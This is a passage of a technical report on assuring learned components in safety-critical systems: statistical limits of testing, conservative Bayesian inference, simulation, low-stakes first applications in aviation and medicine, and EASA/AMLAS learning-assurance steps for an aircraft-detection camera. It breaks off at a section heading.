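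*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (November 2026) gives a statistical method for bounding the probability that the next case will reveal a type of failure not yet seen. The bound remains valid whenever testers decide to stop, so they can keep testing until it falls below a threshold and then release the system. The method is useful when failures are common enough to sort into types, but it does not avoid the 3/n rule. When no failure has appeared, all types are still unseen, so the method must bound the entire failure rate, and n tests cannot do that more tightly than the rule does.

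Once failures occur, showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is even harder. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. If the rate were 5% lower, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles.

A developer who sees a dangerous failure fixes it, and the fix produces a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount, and that only a long run without trouble gives confidence that the fix has not done so. Engineers can trace which functions a change to conventional code affects, but retraining a network can shift every weight, so a correction for pedestrians in yellow raincoats might alter the response to cyclists.

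Frequent updates therefore keep each version's mileage low. In RAND's example, the hundred cars cover 60,000 miles a day. If the developer released a new version every six weeks, each version would accumulate about 2.5 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would show only that its death rate was below about 120 per 100 million miles, roughly a hundred times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier driving is probably too strict, since successive versions have much in common. But a developer who wants to count it needs an argument that the new version is no worse.

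### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can include such arguments. An assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The risk is that the assessor chooses a prior because it gives the desired conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) reduces that risk by having the assessor state only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. It then finds the prior consistent with those probabilities that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

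Take an assessor who is 90% sure that a system will never fail and has no view about the other 10%. In the worst case, all of that 10% belongs to failure rates just above the target r, because those are the unacceptable systems most likely to pass the test. After n clean hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than r is then at least

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−rn))

This reaches 95% when n is about 0.75/r, a quarter of the usual amount. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares RAND's 275 million miles with the reduced figure of 69 million. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the test still takes 750 million hours. An assessor who was 95% sure at the outset would need no test, so nearly all the confidence at these rates comes from the prior.

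CBI does better when it only has to predict whether the system will get through the next period. Given the same 90% belief and t failure-free hours, a formula in Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives at least a 97% chance of another t failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who has no prior beliefs, could claim only a 50% chance.

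A developer can use such predictions to expand in stages, starting with a few vehicles and adding more as they accumulate driving without failures. Bishop and colleagues worked out this policy, which they call "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports their argument that something like it is inevitable because early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong. The policy limits how many people are exposed while that chance is high, but it never establishes a failure rate of one in a billion.

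Justifying the 90% is harder. Salako and Muhammad list successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process as possible grounds. A network that interprets images has a known error rate, so nobody can be 90% sure that it will never fail. The assessor would instead have to argue that those errors almost never lead the vehicle as a whole to cause harm. The 90% is easier to justify for a small network that replaces a known calculation, because testing across its input range and formal proof can support a strong prior.

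CBI often assumes that outcomes are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Observed failures can also greatly increase the amount of testing CBI requires. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied CBI to a record with 43 deaths and found that it needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

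Poor records also make the evidence less reliable. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. An assessor cannot tell from a log that records only "failure" whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even a detailed log cannot show whether a crash would have followed if the monitor had not braked, so analysts have to reconstruct that in simulation.

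### Simulation and deliberately rare events

Simulation can supply almost any number of hours. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real time would cover 3 billion hours in 125 days. The 3/n bound would then hold only for the simulated world. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a count of simulated miles has no technical value without an explanation of how those miles correspond to real ones.

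Suppose a simulator doesn't include mattresses falling off lorries, but on real roads a car meets one every million hours and crashes one time in ten. These crashes alone give a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, and no amount of simulated driving will reveal them. To show by observation that the simulator leaves out nothing that matters at 10⁻⁹, the developer would need billions of hours of real driving for comparison. Simulation is therefore far more convincing for failure rates around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per hour, where developers can check it against real data.

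Test cases have to include the right conditions in the right proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes that developers describe the operating domain as a probability model and draw test cases from it at random. Random sampling gives the estimated failure rate a proper statistical basis, but if the model makes fog half as common as it really is, failures in fog will count half as much as they should in the estimate.

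Accelerated testing makes dangerous events happen more often than they do in reality and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of a car once in a million hours, and the simulator makes this happen once in a thousand. In 100,000 simulated hours there are about 100 such events. If the car crashes in 20 of them, each crash counts for only a thousandth, because the simulator made the event a thousand times too frequent:

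20 × (1/1,000) ÷ 100,000 hours = 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour

In real driving, a crash of this kind would happen on average once every 5 million hours. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a driving test based on this principle. The test uses a traffic model that reproduces realistic driving, then a second version that amplifies the rare, critical events. It estimates the rate, type and severity of crashes. Its developers checked the model's statistics, including those for safety-critical events, against real traffic.

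This method saves time, but its estimate depends on knowing how often each event happens. If lorries shed their loads five times as often as the developer believes, the true rate of crashes from shed loads is five times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any event that nobody thought to include.

Testers who search for hard cases without correcting for how rare those cases are cannot estimate a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains that, for conventional programs, finding a failure this way shows that failure is possible, but finding none does not bound how often it happens. The paper combines exact calculation for some paths through a program with random sampling for the rest, which shrinks the part that needs statistics. This helps little with a large network, because its units can be on or off in too many combinations. Developers also cannot assume that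 a car that handles the hardest scenarios will handle simpler ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* warns that a car can pass a difficult test and then fail after testers remove some of the obstacles.

### Near misses as a substitute for accidents

Precursors such as near misses, hard braking and takeovers by a safety driver are much more common than deaths. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) found that disengagements, in which a vehicle leaves automated mode, were five orders of magnitude more frequent than deaths. If exactly one near miss in 10,000 led to a death, testers could support a claim that a vehicle matches the 2025 death rate by driving about 27,000 miles without a near miss.

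The ratio of near misses to deaths can be estimated from records of human drivers, but a learned system may fail differently. A person who notices a pedestrian late brakes hard, which leaves a trace. A network that never detects the pedestrian does not brake, and if the pedestrian jumps clear, the car's log may show nothing unusual. To measure the ratio directly for the new system, the developer would have to wait for deaths. Near misses are good evidence of which problems to fix first, and a sudden rise in them is a good reason to stop a trial, but they are much weaker evidence of the death rate.

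Developers rarely attempt a complete statistical demonstration. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes gathering statistics on learned components in silent trials, notes that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required. Safety cases use numbers for selected components and qualitative argument for the rest. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software needs an extremely low failure rate. They cited a British nuclear guideline that ruled out claiming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support a claim of 10⁻⁴, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the remaining protection.

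## Choosing the first application: the case for low stakes and the objections

Assurance methods for ordinary software do not work for learned components, and testing alone cannot feasibly show that a component meets aviation's strictest failure-rate requirements. Developers therefore need new methods, and the usual advice is to begin developing them on a low-stakes application, where a wrong output does little harm or someone corrects it in time.

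### The argument and its premises

The advice rests on four premises:

1. Assurance methods for learned components are immature.
2. Developers and regulators find out what evidence is good enough by working on real projects.
3. They will make mistakes along the way, so those mistakes should cost little.
4. What they learn carries over to safety-critical applications.

Few people dispute that methods for assuring machine learning are immature. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA wrote that industry had no such method. It thought regulators might agree on methods for frozen models in highly critical roles within three to five years, and expected models that keep learning in service to take longer.

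The FAA says the evidence has to come from projects because uses of machine learning differ so much that a single guideline may not suit them all. For each project, the FAA and the company therefore agree on criteria in an "issue paper". Once several projects have used similar criteria, the FAA plans to turn those criteria into general guidance, beginning with less critical uses.

Regulators and companies can end up waiting for each other. Pham's *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* quotes an advisory subcommittee's finding that companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because they did not know how to get it certified. Yet the FAA needed their projects in order to work out the rules. The subcommittee asked for a phased plan that would speed up lower-risk applications, where a company risks little by taking part before the rules are settled.

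The last premise has the least evidence. If it is false, low-stakes projects do little damage but do not bring developers closer to a safety-critical application. The FAA expects experience to carry over, but its list of open research questions includes how to scale methods from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones.

### How the FAA and one developer order their steps

Two of the FAA's guiding principles set out the order for introducing machine learning. One is to introduce it incrementally and update assurance methods with experience. The other is to use the "safety continuum", the range of risk that society accepts in different kinds of flying. People expect the most safety from scheduled passenger flights and less from experimental aircraft and small drones.

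Under these principles, a developer can progress to more critical applications in two ways. On a given type of aircraft, it can begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects and move to more critical ones later. It can also try a demanding function first on an aircraft with less strict requirements. The FAA suggests that DAL D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control, whereas a failure that made an airliner crash would call for DAL A. A developer can therefore practise a real control task on a drone without meeting an airliner's requirements.

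Merlin, a Boston company building a system to fly existing aircraft, has published its own order for introducing it. Trank (2024), its certification manager, described the goal as flying with a reduced crew and eventually with none. In May, Merlin (2026) announced that it would enter commercial transport "starting with cargo aircraft", with the system working alongside pilots. According to Quartr's *Merlin (MRLN) Registration filing summary* (2026), the company is focusing first on military customers and plans to expand into civilian markets over the next fifteen years. In August, Merlin (2026) reported reaching the third stage of a certification review in New Zealand, under the rules for smaller aeroplanes.

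Merlin also assumes that experience carries over. Its chief executive says each new type of aircraft requires "adaptation - not reinvention", but this is only a sales argument so far, because the company has not yet certified the system on a series of types.

Lower stakes only partly explain the order in which Merlin chose its applications. A freighter carries fewer people than an airliner, but a large freighter flies over the same cities and has to meet the same US airworthiness standards. A failure on a military transport could also harm its crew. Commercial reasons could have led to much the same order, since Merlin has a military contract worth up to $105 million and presents its cargo system partly as an answer to a pilot shortage.

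### Three ways to lower the stakes

The harm to expect from a learned component is roughly

uses × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

A developer can lower the stakes by choosing a use where errors have less severe consequences, leaving the decision to a person, or narrowing the operating domain. Each of these mainly affects a different factor in the risk.

The reason to start with cargo or small drones is that an uncaught error does less harm. But the surroundings matter as much as the vehicle. A drone that would damage only itself by falling into a wheat field can kill somebody if it falls onto a crowded street.

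Having a person make the final decision reduces the share of errors that nobody catches, but only if that person has enough time and some source of information besides the system's output. A doctor who sees only the word "normal", and not the scan, cannot catch a wrong reading. The National Academies committee notes that advisory systems are now common in medical imaging, where the practitioner remains responsible for the patient, but that this does not fit the usual approach to safety-critical systems, in which developers have to show before deployment that the system is safe without human intervention. Even if a system has a good record as an adviser, developers therefore still have to make much of the case for using it automatically.

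**A narrow operating domain** mainly reduces the error rate, because the system meets fewer unfamiliar situations. It also makes test results more trustworthy, because test conditions are closer to real use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) contrasts a truck in an open-pit mine with a driverless car sold to millions of people. For the truck, an assessor might justify 92% confidence that the design will never cause an accident. By the paper's conservative calculation, a period without accidents then supports 95% confidence that there will be none over a further period five times as long.

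How long that lasts depends on how fast the fleet grows. With a fixed number of trucks, one clean year supports the next five. If new trucks join at a constant rate, the fleet uses up the allowance faster, and one clean year supports only √6 − 1 (about 1.45) years. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years and then ten more enter service every month. When production starts, the period covered drops to 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the period never drops below about 15 months.

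Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have such strong prior confidence in the consumer car. They also point out that accidents in a narrow domain can still be severe. A vehicle that carries dangerous materials around a chemical plant may have extreme safety requirements even if its route is simple.

### One model in three roles

A hypothetical network reads the dose from photographs of prescriptions and is wrong once in 1,000 readings, or 1,000 times in a million. We assume that one in ten wrong doses that reach a patient causes serious harm. The table shows what happens when a hospital uses the network in three roles.

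| Role | Share of errors caught | Errors left | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts how much of each drug to order; staff later compare its readings with the pharmacy's records | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Suggests the dose to a pharmacist, who also reads the prescription | 95% | 50 | 5 |
| Sets an infusion pump directly; a simple check rejects impossible doses | 20% | 800 | 80 |

The network is identical in all three, so its error rate alone is not enough to judge whether it is safe to use. For the pump to harm no more patients than the pharmacist's version, the network could be wrong at most once in 16,000 readings. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 48,000 readings without an error to support a claim that the error rate is that low.

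The developer also learns more from the safer roles. Staff comparing records would find 990 of the 1,000 errors and the pharmacist would find 950, but the pump's check would reveal only 200. The developer would learn of many of the other 800 only after a patient was harmed, if at all.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer with several possible first applications can put the same five questions to each of them.

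1. **Severity: what is the worst that an uncaught error could do?** The answer should cover the whole system, including people who never use it. Carmakers' hazard analysis also rates exposure, meaning how often the dangerous situation arises, and controllability, meaning how easily people can avoid the harm.
2. **Reversibility: can somebody undo the effect?** A hospital can return surplus stock, but it cannot take back a drug that has entered a patient's blood.
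3. **Time to correct: is there enough time to notice and act?** The incubator's nurse needed 10 seconds, and the design had to leave room for them.
4. **Does the right answer become known?** This is easiest when the output does not change what happens next. If a car's monitor allows a planned movement, later sensor data show whether it was right, but if it brakes, analysts have to work out the answer in simulation. In a large US trial of warning systems for connected cars, Salako and Muhammad report, the researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts used such records to sort warnings into valid, false and missed ones.
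5. **Volume of feedback: how often will people use it?** By the 3/n rule, an error-free test that supports a rate below one in 1,000 takes 300 days at ten uses a day, and three days at a thousand.

The developer should rule out any application that does poorly on severity, reversibility or time, unless a safeguard can fix the problem. Among the remaining applications, the developer should prefer the one that shows soonest, and for the most outputs, whether they were correct, because even a harmless application teaches the developer little without that feedback.

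Here is the procedure applied to three invented aviation projects:

| | Sorting photographs of an airframe for an inspector who examines all of them | Suggesting a fuel-saving altitude to the crew | Choosing an emergency landing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Some wasted time | Wasted fuel, if the crew and controllers still check that the altitude is safe | Deaths |
| Reversible? | Yes | Yes, except for the fuel | No |
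| Time to correct | Hours | Minutes | Perhaps seconds |
| Right answer known? | Usually, from the inspection | Partly, since nobody flies the other altitude | Rarely |
| Feedback | Many photographs per aircraft | A few suggestions per flight | Almost none |

Sorting photographs is the best first project, unless the airline lets the inspector skip the photographs that the network ranks lowest. A missed crack could then bring down an aircraft, and the developer would have to answer all five questions again.

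### Methods carry over but failure rates do not

A team that has finished the photograph project knows how to collect and label data, how to look for misleading cues, and what its regulator will ask. It also has a measured error rate, but that rate applies only to the same network on the same mix of photographs.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence a good record provides after even a mild change in operating conditions. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city during autumn and winter and now has to operate there, unchanged, in spring and summer. An assessor is 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in spring and summer than in autumn and winter, since bad weather is rarer. For each period, the assessor is also 80% sure that the car fails in at most one driving scenario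 in 10,000.

The assessor wants to claim that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 extra summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add less and less, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how far the confidence can rise.

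This case is favourable because the car and the streets are the same and the weather is better. Moving from sorting photographs to guiding an aircraft changes both the task and the network, and the calculation does not yet cover changes to the system. A low-stakes system's record should therefore count for very little in a claim about the failure rate of a safety-critical successor.

The argument for low stakes still holds, because its first two premises concern a lack of assurance methods rather than a lack of operating experience. But the developer has to budget for a full new set of tests at each step, and should choose a first application that resembles the later one. The FAA plans to study three kinds of use separately: a network that replaces a mathematical calculation, one that recognises features in an image, and one that perceives the aircraft's surroundings. A team that wants to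 build a runway detector would learn far more from sorting photographs than from approximating a fuel calculation, even though the fuel calculation is easier to assure.

### An adviser can become the real decision-maker

Advice is low-stakes only while somebody checks it. After months of correct readings, the pharmacist may only glance at the prescription or stop looking at it. If the share of errors caught drops from 95% to 60%, 400 wrong doses get through instead of 50, and 40 patients suffer serious harm instead of 5. Measuring the network's error rate would not reveal the problem, because the network has not changed. Drivers who supervise automation and clinicians who receive automated advice face the same problem.

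Management decisions can weaken human checks without anybody becoming careless. If a hospital buys a system so that one pharmacist can handle four times as many prescriptions, the pharmacist may not have time to read each one. In aviation, reducing the crew also removes a person who could have caught an error. The FAA holds that when automation takes over a task from people, responsibility for safe operation shifts to the system's designer. The designer then needs stronger evidence that the system is safe, even if it is still described as an assistant.

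The remedy is to classify a role by what people actually do, and to keep measuring what they do. The hospital could give its pharmacists 50 altered readings among test prescriptions that no patient will receive. A pharmacist who catches 95% of errors would find about 47 of them, and one who catches 60% would find about 30, so even this small test would usually reveal such a drop. The test should look like ordinary work, because people check more carefully when they know somebody is watching. If the share caught falls below a limit set in advance, the hospital has to restore the checking or treat the network as a safety-critical component.

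### Low-stakes products may not pay for rigorous assurance

A company that sells photograph-sorting software has little reason to assure it as if lives depended on it, and its customers probably won't ask for that. The National Academies committee observes that in lower-risk sectors a demonstration or testimonials are commonly enough to create confidence, and users can presume a new system works until it fails.

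The FAA wants assurance in proportion to risk, because excessive demands would discourage the projects that are supposed to provide experience. This is sensible for each product, but it complicates the larger plan of using low-risk projects to prepare for safety-critical ones. A team that does only the limited assurance work its product needs will not practise the more rigorous work that a safety-critical application demands.

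A developer can avoid this problem by deliberately applying a few strict methods to a low-stakes product. It might trace every requirement to the data, or have independent reviewers check the labels, and treat the extra work as preparation for the next product. This makes sense for a company like Merlin, which hopes to use one core system on many aircraft, but less sense for a company with no plans beyond its first product.

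Public bodies can fill part of the gap. The FAA funds research on assurance methods for both low-criticality and safety-critical uses, and Singapore and the European Union have begun using regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test systems under supervision. Without such support, the market may produce many low-stakes products but little evidence about how to assure the critical ones.

A company may also rely on popularity instead of evidence when it moves to a more critical role. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it enters broad use, instead of leaving investigators to examine it after accidents. It also proposes that independent boards review deployment plans in advance, as ethics boards do for research on human subjects.

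### Delay can cost lives

Keeping a system in a minor role has a price if it would already do better than people in a major one. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that releasing cars slightly *worse* than human drivers could save lives overall, if early use helped developers improve them faster. Kalra and Groves then modelled the release of cars slightly better than human drivers in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the same organisation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States:

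| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before release |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years after release | 30 years after release |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people buy self-driving cars, how quickly the cars improve, and how much people drive. RAND reports that waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. The totals were comparable at best, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Kalra was married to the president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, though RAND states that neither he nor the company influenced the study.

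The result depends heavily on what happens long after release. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had covered 1% of the miles and been 10% safer, they would have saved about 37 of them. Most of the 1.1 million lives saved depend on decades of wider use and on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. A developer that can improve its cars almost as quickly with a small fleet loses much less by delaying a wide release for a few years.

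Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, identify a more serious weakness in the 2017 study, which assumed that everybody knows exactly how safe the cars are when they go on sale. In practice, demonstrating even a 20% advantage over human drivers takes billions of miles, so before release a regulator could not tell a car that is 10% safer than a human driver from one that is 10% more dangerous.

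Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which only deployment can settle how safe the cars are, but developers must justify deployment beforehand. They would let developers release the cars without proof of safety, given a reasonable expectation of it backed by as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering and a sound safety culture. Developers could begin with a small pilot, and would have to investigate near misses without waiting for deaths. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a poor first version is acceptable because later updates will fix it.

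The choice of benchmark also matters because average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, as Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. If such drivers covered 5% of the miles and caused 30% of the crashes, everyone else would crash at 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 74%, of the average rate. A car that was 10% better than average would then crash about 22% more often than the sober, attentive drivers. Koopman and Widen add that fewer deaths overall is not enough if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people. For example, a fleet that saved a hundred passengers but killed fifty more pedestrians would pass a test based on total deaths.

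Public reaction could also undo the benefit. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. Kalra thought the right moment for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". A good record may not prevent a backlash. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites both Waymo's figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle.

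*The Enemy of Good* compares standards for selling cars to the public, so it argues against waiting for near perfection, not against starting in a small area. The objection is stronger where people now perform badly. Suppose the prescription network is offered to a hospital with no pharmacist, where exhausted staff misread one dose in 200 and nobody checks them. They give 5,000 wrong doses per million prescriptions, and the network connected directly to the pump would give 800. If the network's mistakes are no more dangerous than the staff's, using it only to forecast stock would allow 4,200 extra wrong doses and 420 extra cases of serious harm per million prescriptions.

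An advantage that large is also quick to confirm. The hospital could run the network on 10,000 of its own prescriptions without acting on the readings, and have rested staff establish the right answers. If the network made 10 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 mistakes per thousand, well below the staff's 5 per thousand. The low-stakes stage could then last weeks instead of years. If the advantage were only 10%, fewer people would die each year because of the wait, but no affordable trial could show that the advantage existed.

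## Specifying the task and the data, and verifying the trained model

For any application, the developer has to state what the learned component must do, collect data that represent the task, and check the trained model against both. Aviation has the most detailed procedure for this. The running example is a hypothetical camera system for light aircraft. A neural network detects other aircraft in the images, and the system warns the pilot when one is on a collision course. The Swiss company Daedalean has built a real system of this kind, which it and EASA used as a test case for assuring neural networks.

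### Learning assurance, the W-shaped process and AMLAS

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so the developer has to justify each decision about the data and the training instead, and check the outcome. EASA and Daedalean arranged this work in the shape of a W in 2020. The conventional V has one low point, the code. The W has two, the trained model and the installed model:

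- The first descent runs from the requirements through the data to training.
- At the middle peak, the developer verifies the trained model on the development computer.
- The second descent converts the model for the onboard computer.
- The final climb verifies the installed model and then the whole system.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) also describes an independent check that the developer used the data correctly throughout.

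The University of York's method, AMLAS, covers mostly the same topics. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a process with template arguments for a safety case. The six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence.

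The table combines the two methods. The warning signs in the last column are ones an assessor could look for in the camera project.

| Stage | What it produces | A sign that it was done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and requirements | An operating domain with ranges; requirements linked to hazards | A target such as "95% accurate" that no hazard explains |
| Data management | Data requirements; separate training, validation and test sets; a record of each image's origin | Images from one flight in both the training and test sets |
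| Training | Design choices, training records, a trained model | Nobody knows how many versions the team tried on the test set |
| Verification of the trained model | Results for each scenario; an analysis of the failures | A single overall score |
| Installation | The converted model, with evidence that it behaves like the original | Tests ran only on the development computer |
| Independent check | Confirmation that the data met the requirements and were used properly | The people who trained the model also signed this off |

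These methods are clearer about what to produce than about how to produce it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into requirements for a network and its data.

EASA's rules are not in force yet either. It proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee drafting the industry standard ED-324, aims to publish it by 31 December 2026. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first edition will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled data. It will also be limited to DAL C or below, so a developer whose hazard analysis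 calls for DAL A or B will not be able to use it.

### From the hazard to measurable requirements

The developer first specifies the operating domain. For the camera system, this might be daylight, visibility of at least 8 km, other aircraft with wingspans of 10 to 40 metres, and closing speeds of up to 120 metres per second.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from those in which the network has to work. Some conditions matter only to the network, such as how much vibration blurs the camera's images. The network's conditions can also be narrower than the system's. For example, if the network performs poorly when the sun is low, the developer can exclude low sun from the network's conditions, but the rest of the system then has to deal with it because the aircraft will still fly towards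 the sun.

The hazard is a collision with an aircraft that the pilot has not seen. Suppose a pilot needs 15 seconds after a warning to find the other aircraft, decide what to do and turn away. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, the aircraft get 1,800 metres closer in that time. If the system needs another 5 seconds to confirm a detection, the network has to detect the other aircraft when it is at least 2,400 metres away. At that distance, a 10-metre wingspan covers about 0.24 degrees, or about 16 pixels on a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees. The network must therefore recognise aircraft that small, and the training images have to include them.

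The allowed miss rate also follows from the hazard. Suppose the safety analysis allows one unwarned encounter per 100,000 flight hours, and an aircraft comes onto a collision course once in 1,000 hours. The system may then miss at most

10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻³ = 1% of encounters

Pilots soon ignore a system that often gives false warnings, so the rate of false warnings needs a limit too. At ten images per second, a limit of one false warning per 10 flight hours allows only one per 360,000 images.

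Developers have to measure the miss rate per encounter rather than per image. One network that misses the aircraft in 1% of images might overlook it for a tenth of a second now and then, which does no harm. Another with the same rate might overlook a white glider against a white cloud in every image of an encounter and never give a warning.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that in AMLAS, the safety requirements for a learned component always concern performance and robustness. In the camera project, performance covers the miss rate and false warnings, and robustness means keeping both within their limits as light, haze and sensor noise vary. An assessor can test the requirements by picking any number in them and asking which hazard it came from. If the pilot's 15 seconds changes, the 1,800 metres, the 16 pixels and the data should change too.

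### Accuracy targets for each scenario

An overall limit of 1% still leaves room for a dangerous system. Here are two invented networks:

| Scenario | Share of encounters | Network A misses | Network B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft against the sky | 70% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Other aircraft against the ground | 25% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Other aircraft near a low sun | 5% | 12% | 0.8% |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.77% | 0.76% |

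Both networks meet the limit on average, but network A misses about one aircraft in eight near a low sun, where the pilot is also least likely to see the aircraft unaided. The National Academies committee recommends that developers divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios and set a target for each. For example, a developer could set a lower miss rate for scenarios near the sun, because a miss there is more dangerous, and then use a training method that gives more weight to errors in those scenarios.

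Verifying a separate target for each scenario takes more test data. By the 3/n rule, verifying a limit of 1% takes about 300 encounters without a miss in each scenario, or 6,000 for a catalogue of 20 scenarios. Even network B, with a true miss rate of 0.8%, would probably fail, because it would get through 300 encounters without a miss only about one time in eleven. The developer therefore has to aim for a miss rate well below the limit.

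This cost tempts developers to keep the catalogue short and the scenarios broad. An assessor should therefore check how failures are distributed within each scenario. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA led by Airbus Protect, discusses the same issue for a system meant to find 95% of the damage on an aircraft's surface. If the other 5% were all dents of one kind, the system would be unable to detect that kind of dent.

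### Specifying and collecting the data

For each scenario, the developer must specify how much data to collect and what must vary within it. The National Academies committee suggests collecting a small trial dataset to plot a learning curve, which shows how the error falls as the training set grows. Suppose the network misses 4% of aircraft near the sun after training on 10,000 images and 2% after 40,000. If each further fourfold increase also halves the miss rate, the network will need 160,000 images to reach 1% and 640,000 to reach 0.5%. The developer may then decide that adding a second camera or narrowing the domain costs less than collecting more images.

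**Coverage.** EASA suggests dividing the operating domain into cells and counting the examples in each. Five conditions, such as distance, background, sun angle, visibility and type of aircraft, with four bands for each, give 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and an empty cell shows what data to collect next. Ten conditions give over a million cells, most of which will be empty. The count also doesn't measure coverage of conditions that nobody listed. The MLEAP Consortium tried a range of tools for judging whether data are complete and representative, and all of them gave fuzzy results that needed expert analysis.

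EASA also asks for data sets that follow the distribution of real conditions, so if 5% of encounters happen near a low sun, a sample of 10,000 encounters should contain 500 of them. The developer can reconcile this with collecting extra images of rare scenarios by using the data differently at each step. The training set can contain as many low-sun images as the network needs. The test set can contain enough encounters in every scenario to measure each miss rate, and the developer can then weight those rates by how often each scenario occurs. Calibration, described below, still needs data in realistic proportions.

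**Labels.** People who label the images by hand cannot mark an aircraft they cannot see. The hardest cases would drop out of the data unnoticed, and the measured miss rate would be lower than the real one. In the camera project, the developer can stage encounters with a second aircraft that records its own position by satellite. Software can then calculate where that aircraft is in each image, even when a person cannot see it.

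**An independent test set.** The developer needs three sets of data: a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final verification. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no examples with the other two. This rule is too weak for video, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are different examples but almost the same picture. The developer should therefore assign each flight to a single set, and preferably each region and aircraft type too.

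The National Academies committee goes further and would have a separate verification team specify and collect its own data. If several teams independently write much the same list of data requirements, that is good evidence that the list is sound. If the verification team includes crop-dusters and the developers did not, the project has found a gap with little effort.

### Training without wearing out the test set

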